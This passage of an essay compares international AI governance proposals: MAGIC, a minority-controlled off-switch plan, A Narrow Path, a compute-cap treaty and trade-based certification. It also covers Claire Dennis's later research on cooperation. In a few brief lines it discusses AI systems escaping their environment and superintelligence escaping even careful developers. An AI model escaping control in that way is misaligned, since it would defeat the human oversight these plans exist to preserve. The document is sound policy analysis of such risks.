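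Voting rules offer little protection if the host country can seize the computers, so the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the model's weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could use the full model. MAGIC could adopt both measures, but China would probably not accept an American majority.

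### Giving a minority the power to stop

The 2026 Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on MAGIC and tries to protect a central project from its own leaders. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced compute in a few monitored facilities and supervise AI development there. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and a parliamentary body could dismiss them.

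The plan's main addition is an off-switch that the organisation does not control. A minority of member states (30%, as an illustration) could remotely shut down compute, including the organisation's own. The threshold is low enough that a majority cannot protect a dangerous project, and high enough that one state or a handful cannot abuse the switch. As a last resort, states with the military means could also destroy a facility, so the organisation would place its facilities far from cities to limit casualties.

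This would address an important gap in MAGIC, because smaller countries could still stop the work if the leadership were captured or the largest members colluded. Under MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, the United States and China could each veto a lasting tightening of the limits.

But members could also use the power to shut down AI for extortion. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined and each had one vote, 58 governments could shut down the world's main AI facilities, and might threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. A hacker who gained control of the switch could do the same. Shutting down the computers also wouldn't stop a weapon or a plan that the AI had already produced, so members would have to notice misuse early.

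The military option is riskier still. A government might mistake permitted research for a bid for dominance and attack a site in a nuclear-armed country. The plan's author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But those strikes came during a war, so they are weak evidence about how a country would respond to a surprise attack in peacetime. The author remains unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The minority vote seems worth keeping without the missiles, though it would then work only if every host country left the switches in working order.

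*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) makes a similar proposal, for a single AGI controlled mainly by a Global AGI Agency. The United Nations, the IEEE (an engineering association) and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency. The AGI would follow the Open Agency model, one of MAGIC's two candidate designs. Bullock lists ten challenges, including centralised power, unfair representation, resistance from companies and the limits of democratic accountability. Nearly all of them would apply to MAGIC, though none is about it specifically. Democratic accountability is one of the agency's four core elements, yet Bullock still counts its limits as an unsolved problem, so adding a voting rule to MAGIC would be only a first step.

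### The cost to innovation

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one institution. This concession is awkward because safety research is MAGIC's main purpose. If MAGIC's leaders rejected the safest design, nobody else could test it at scale.

Each laboratory in their fallback network of fewer than ten would have its own scientific direction. Some versions of the proposal would also give outside researchers supervised remote access to a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power. They would use it to study fundamental problems, such as how to interpret a model's internal workings or prove limits on its behaviour.

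The network looks better than the single site. Scientists in one laboratory could check another's claims, which would help with safety proofs and give MAGIC some of the internal scrutiny it lacks. But thieves would have more places to attack. Forethought, writing about centralised projects in general, also warns that teams inside a single organisation can race one another.

The MAGIC proposal is meant to leave most AI development outside the consortium alone, including narrow systems such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection. So far, this would largely hold for scientific models. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none, although some could still exceed MAGIC's lower cap. But Meta's Movie Gen, which only generates video, took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the cap. The cap limits compute regardless of how narrow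 a system is, so reliably sparing narrow AI would require explicit exceptions like MIRI's.

MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP would mainly burden general-purpose models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the cap, and Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The numbers have risen since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, by the start of 2027.

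If the cap had taken effect in October 2023, it would have blocked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, along with smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1. Researchers in many fields use general models like these, so an exception for narrow scientific tools would not have preserved their research. MAGIC might have supplied equivalents after proving them safe, but nobody can say when. The ban would also have affected smaller companies. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many start-ups could afford.

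A higher cap would reduce these losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in several proposals for international AI agreements and finds that outright bans start at thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The highest figure comes from a later plan by Miotti, which would also license or monitor training runs above 10^25. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed every model for which Epoch AI had a compute estimate in mid-2025, including the largest, xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. But private companies would then have kept racing one another, with training runs up to a thousand times MAGIC's original limit.

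## What alternatives have been proposed, and what did Claire Dennis argue later?

MAGIC would combine a laboratory that builds advanced AI, a system of inspection, and a ban on every other developer. Most other plans have only one or two of these elements.

Two of the main alternatives appeared shortly before MAGIC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would check how well each country regulates its developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a joint laboratory for "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI resources other than the United States and China.

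In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban that did not include a laboratory. He was then the lead author of another plan, *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024.

| Proposal | Who builds advanced AI? | Are outsiders banned? | Who inspects? | Which states must join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MAGIC alone | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | Member states, which also check one another | Open to all, but unworkable without the United States and China |
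| AI Safety Project | Existing companies | No | Nobody, unless states create a separate body | No fixed list; Britain and the United States would probably lead |
| Bridge-power partnership | The partnership, in competition with American and Chinese developers | No | Nobody | Several bridge powers |
| IAIO | Companies, supervised by national regulators | No, but uncertified countries face trade restrictions | The IAIO audits countries; their regulators inspect companies | A small group could start |
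| Compute-cap treaty | Nobody above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | States at first, then a planned agency | Any two states |
| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years; a joint laboratory does research | Yes | National regulators, then international bodies | Countries act separately at first; major powers join later |

None of these plans is a reply to MAGIC.

### Laboratories without a monopoly

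The phrase "CERN for AI" can describe very different projects. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, points out that such a project could consolidate AI development or work alongside existing developers, and he is not sure he wants to keep using the term. Miotti and Wasil call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", and its monopoly makes it an extreme case of consolidation.

The AI Safety Project would have its own computing power and engineers, and leading companies would agree to give it access to their models. Its researchers would look for ways to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues see two main problems. Companies might refuse access, because a researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where they may be most useful.

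They suggest joint appointments to keep researchers in touch with the companies, and different levels of access for different kinds of work. Ordinary access to a model is enough to develop many safety tests. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, but those of an older, less sensitive model may be sufficient.

MAGIC would avoid both problems, because it would own the most advanced models and its safety researchers would work beside the people building them. But it would also be a much bigger risk, because if it failed, nobody else could legally work on models above the cap. A failed AI Safety Project would waste money and some researchers' time, but companies and universities would carry on with their own safety work.

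Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that lack it. Countries could receive access as a reward for accepting international rules. But a model powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous to share, so Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. MAGIC would face a similar choice, but its proposal offers open membership and has no rule for excluding anyone on these grounds.

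Abecassis and colleagues propose the bridge-power partnership because they worry that mid-sized countries will have to either depend on American or Chinese AI, which a foreign government could restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. They want these countries to pool their chips, researchers and data in a few shared facilities and license the resulting models to members.

In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American spending, but argue that it could compete through better methods, as DeepSeek did, and through planned European data centres with more than 100,000 chips each. They also project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, which is affordable for a group of rich countries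 but very difficult for one.

Their evidence on talent is less convincing. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left those countries long ago for well-paid jobs in California, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

The partnership could start without the United States or China, a considerable advantage over MAGIC, but it would add another competitor to the race that MAGIC is meant to end. At the slower H100 speed used earlier, 79,000 chips could reach MAGIC's cap in about nine hours, so almost any model worth building would be illegal under MAGIC. The partnership would still depend on American chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* has a similar aim for Europe and presents a joint laboratory partly as a remedy for the continent's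 scattered investment in technology.

### Inspection through trade

Trager and colleagues propose a less intrusive version of an "IAEA for AI". An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and each country's own regulator would apply international minimum standards to its companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

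They take this idea partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines but can't ground an aircraft itself. If a country falls short, the American regulator can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. An airline that wants access to a large market therefore has a reason to want good regulation at home.

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, countries would eventually have to write the trade penalties into their own laws to be certified. International penalties often fail because each government waits for others to act. These penalties would apply by default, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid them.

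National regulators would deal with the companies, so the United States would be less worried about foreign inspectors learning its companies' secrets. The plan's main weakness is that it covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue outside it, whereas MAGIC's ban would apply to everyone. Trade penalties would probably also have less effect on the United States, because other countries want its AI products and chips.

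*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a more recent proposal, would give inspectors stronger powers. It recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight. According to the summary *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Companies that passed could continue, whereas under MAGIC they would have to stop at the cap regardless of what an audit found.

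The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, comes closer to MAGIC. It suggests four levels of control. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

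That last level partly addresses the objection to MAGIC's exemption from the compute cap, because the joint laboratory would have its own limit. A separate agency would monitor compliance, so the laboratory would not be policing its potential competitors. Somebody would still have to define the boundary between "very high" and "extreme" risk.

### The compute-cap treaty

Miotti's treaty goes further by exempting no laboratory. States would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. The lower figure could serve as the Frontier Threshold missing from MAGIC. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they needed.

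Miotti's introduction calls MAGIC a "concrete and promising proposal", though the articles of the treaty do not mention it. Article VI would commit members to negotiate the creation of an international agency with some of MAGIC's functions. The agency would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti's plan could therefore lead to something like MAGIC, but only after states had agreed on the ban.

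The draft does not explain how the agency would study very powerful systems during the ban. The agency might have to work on models below the cap, or members might have to add the exemption the treaty leaves out.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force, but it would do almost nothing until the United States and China joined. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a strict reading would leave much of the computation uncounted. A better definition would easily fix this.

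The treaty bans possessing and using models above the cap, as well as training them. If states ratified it today, they would have to withdraw models that people already use and try to recover open ones that anyone could have downloaded. Like *Taking control*, it calls for regular tests of emergency shutdown plans. It adds a hotline between governments and protection for whistleblowers, which MAGIC's secrecy rules lack.

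### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. Phase 0 would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions strong enough to keep those controls in place. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and then develop "transformative AI under human control".

National governments could begin Phase 0 without waiting for a treaty. They would prohibit AI systems that can escape their environment or improve other AI systems at machine speed. Developers would have to justify a system's safety before deploying it, and governments would license training, computing facilities and applications separately. These rules cover abilities that a small model might also have, so they depend less on compute than MAGIC's cap does.

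The joint laboratory in Phase 1 is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. It keeps MAGIC's main idea that countries would do research together while a ban held back competitors. One reader of ControlAI's summary described the core of the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The main change is that the laboratory no longer comes first. Governments would first secure two decades without superintelligence, and the laboratory would work within that period.

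Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, quotes the plan for an Executive Board to govern Phase 1. Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats and vetoes, and a wider Council would elect its other members by a two-thirds majority. The MAGIC proposal has no equivalent arrangement.

At a webinar Wood chaired, an audience member objected that vetoes could make the rules unenforceable and leave other countries economically marginalised. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust replied that states could agree much faster if the powerful ones kept their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty with vetoes for Phase 0, followed by a stronger one for the long term. This is sensible, but powerful states would have little reason to give up their vetoes later.

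Readers also questioned the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. One thought it would be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that it covers only "found systems", which developers create through mathematical optimisation instead of programming by hand. The reader answered that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. Another reader argued that monitoring large data centres would not stop algorithmic progress, which is also the main technical objection to MAGIC.

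In June 2025, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an exercise in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Giftson (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, found vague definitions, a weak technical basis for the rules on capabilities, and too few incentives for states to sign. Giftson also thought that the licensing system was unfair and that the plan did not prepare for rare, extreme events.

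Another entry examined how the plan would work in China. The plan relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, which is unrealistic in a one-party state. Local officials might also protect a successful laboratory because it brought investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

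The suggested remedy is to ask for competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already combines regulators under party control with IAEA inspections. A harder problem is that China would lose one reason to comply once it could make enough advanced chips itself. All these criticisms are of *A Narrow Path*, but the last applies equally to MAGIC, which would use chip access to reward members and punish outsiders.

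Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) compares a pause with a monopoly more directly, though without naming MAGIC. The case for a monopoly is that a pause cannot last. As the technology spreads, some reckless group will eventually build superintelligence, so a careful international team should build it first. Wood replies that superintelligence might escape even from a careful team, and that a pause could last longer than expected because narrow AI could help governments detect secret projects. He would start with a pause like Phase 0 and move to a single developer only if the science went well.

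ControlAI has since concentrated on national laws. Its campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, includes draft bills for Britain and the United States and calls for bans on superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research. These laws could prepare the way for a treaty that creates a joint laboratory, but would not create one themselves.

### Dennis's later work

Dennis has taken a different direction from Miotti. Her 2023 paper with Hausenloy was about the role of an existing organisation, the United Nations, and much of her later work is about where governments have good reasons to cooperate.

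Dennis was the lead author of *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), which she wrote with a large group of researchers. International agreements are slow and expensive, so the group looked for the issues on which they would bring the greatest benefits. They assessed nine policy areas using four factors:

- **Cross-border externalities:** AI developed in one country may harm or benefit people in another.
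- **Regulatory arbitrage:** developers may move their work to countries with looser rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate AI alone.
- **Interoperability:** companies and regulators benefit when different countries' rules work together.

For example, all four factors favour international cooperation on overseeing compute providers, where MAGIC's enforcement would begin. Cross-border effects are large because a model trained in one country's data centre can cause harm anywhere. Regulatory arbitrage is possible because a developer that one provider turns away can rent chips abroad over the internet. Many governments could not audit a large provider on their own. Providers also work in many countries and would prefer one set of reporting rules.

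Dennis and her colleagues found strong benefits for this area, as well as for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (ways to trace where a piece of content came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and chip distribution.

The result for chips is a difficulty for MAGIC, whose members would eventually have to control chips jointly. But the four factors measure states' incentives to cooperate, not how much a policy would reduce the risk of extinction, so joint control could still be worthwhile to someone who thought that risk was high.

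Dennis also contributed to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The paper grew out of a July 2024 meeting of experts and concludes that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. A body that includes every country gains political support but is slower and less focused. One that relies on peer-reviewed research is more rigorous but misses the latest confidential information from AI companies.

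The proposed solution was for the UN to produce broad reports with close involvement from governments, while independent scientists wrote a separate annual report on advanced AI. Something close to this now exists, since the UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and the independent International AI Safety Report has continued alongside it. The argument is about scientific advice, so it does not rule out a single developer, but MAGIC would face the same conflict between including everyone and acting quickly.

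In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis and several co-authors took up another subject that MAGIC had left open. They consider three ways to spread the gains from AI: sharing the resources needed to develop it, widening access to finished systems, and sharing the money it earns. Governments could do any of these while private companies continued to build AI, and MAGIC could use them too.

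These papers do not amount to a rejection of MAGIC. They have many authors and address narrower questions than who should be allowed to build AGI. The MAGIC paper also allowed for other international bodies alongside the consortium.

The two approaches carry different political risks. If governments choose issues one at a time, the United States and China can agree to report serious incidents while still disagreeing about chips. Klein and Patrick (2024), also at the Carnegie Endowment, expect AI governance to develop into a set of overlapping institutions of this kind. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* likewise argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical steps, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety. A monopoly needs both countries to accept almost everything at once. However, even if they agreed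 on all five of the areas that Dennis and her colleagues rated highly, their companies could still race each other to build AGI.
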